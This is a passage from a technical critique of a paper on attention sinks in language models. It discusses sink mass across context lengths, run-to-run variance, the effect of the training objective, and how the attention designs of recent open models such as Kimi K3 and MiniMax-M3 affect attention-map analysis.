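The softmax model's sink mass falls as the text gets longer, but more slowly than an even share of attention does. The sink has about 7 times an even share at 96 tokens and 16 times at 768. The paper reports 30 and 97 times because it uses the even share for the last query alone.

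The comparison between designs is inconclusive. Three training runs of the softmax model gave sink masses of 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%, so the difference between their average of 31.6% and 26.1% could easily be chance. The gates also stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.69, compared with 0.12 in the model of Qiu, Wang and colleagues. The hybrid did no better than guessing on the retrieval task.

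A change in training had a clearer effect. When the softmax model had to predict only the final answer rather than every token, its sink mass at 96 tokens fell from 31.6% to 4.9%, close to an even spread. All three runs gave nearly the same value, and the model answered about as many questions correctly as before. Having to predict every token therefore seems to cause most of the sink in this small model.

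The paper also argues that a weaker sink does not make a model use its context more evenly, but its evidence is inconsistent. The text describes the gated model at 768 tokens as much better at finding facts near the end, while the table of accuracy by quarter shows 35.7% in the first quarter and 35.9% in the last.

The measurements at a million tokens have been planned but not yet made. The plan is to test Kimi K3, a large open model with a million-token window, at seven text lengths. The sink will count as fixed if its attention mass stays below 5% at every length, and as not fixed if it exceeds 20% at any length.

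### Designs in current open models

Open models have not settled on one attention design. The table lists two models from 2026 and two earlier ones, along with how each design affects attention maps.

| Model | Attention | Effect on a map |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 (2026) | Softmax over selected blocks, without a sink logit | First-token sink remains |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 69 linear layers and 24 gated softmax layers | Most layers have no softmax map; the others need the gate |
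| Qwen3-Next (2025) | Output gate | Links need the gate |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Sink logit | Rows sum to less than 1 |

MiniMax-M3 uses the attention design by Lai and colleagues. They plotted eight heads from each of two layers in another model with this design, and all sixteen gave the first token a substantial share of the attention. A researcher working with MiniMax-M3 will therefore probably need the full sink correction.

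Kimi K3 poses a different problem. A linear attention layer stores earlier tokens in a memory of fixed size, which fades as new tokens arrive. For the simplified layer in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, one can still write the output, before its gate, as a sum over earlier tokens:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \big(q_i^\top D_{ij}\, k_j\big)\, v_j$$

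The matrix $D_{ij}$ describes how much of token $j$ has faded by position $i$. The number in brackets serves as an attention weight, but it can be negative, and the numbers in a row have no fixed sum. Coverage therefore has no clear meaning for these layers. Kimi K3's own layers also correct old entries in the memory, so a token's contribution depends in part on the tokens that follow it.

A sparse map of Kimi K3's softmax layers covers only 24 of its 93 layers. Information can move between positions in the other 69, which are linear layers, without leaving a link in that map, so a missing link is even weaker evidence that no information moved than it would be in an ordinary transformer. The model's average sink mass should also be read as covering only those 24 layers. Counting the linear layers as zero could make the average look low compared with an ordinary model's.
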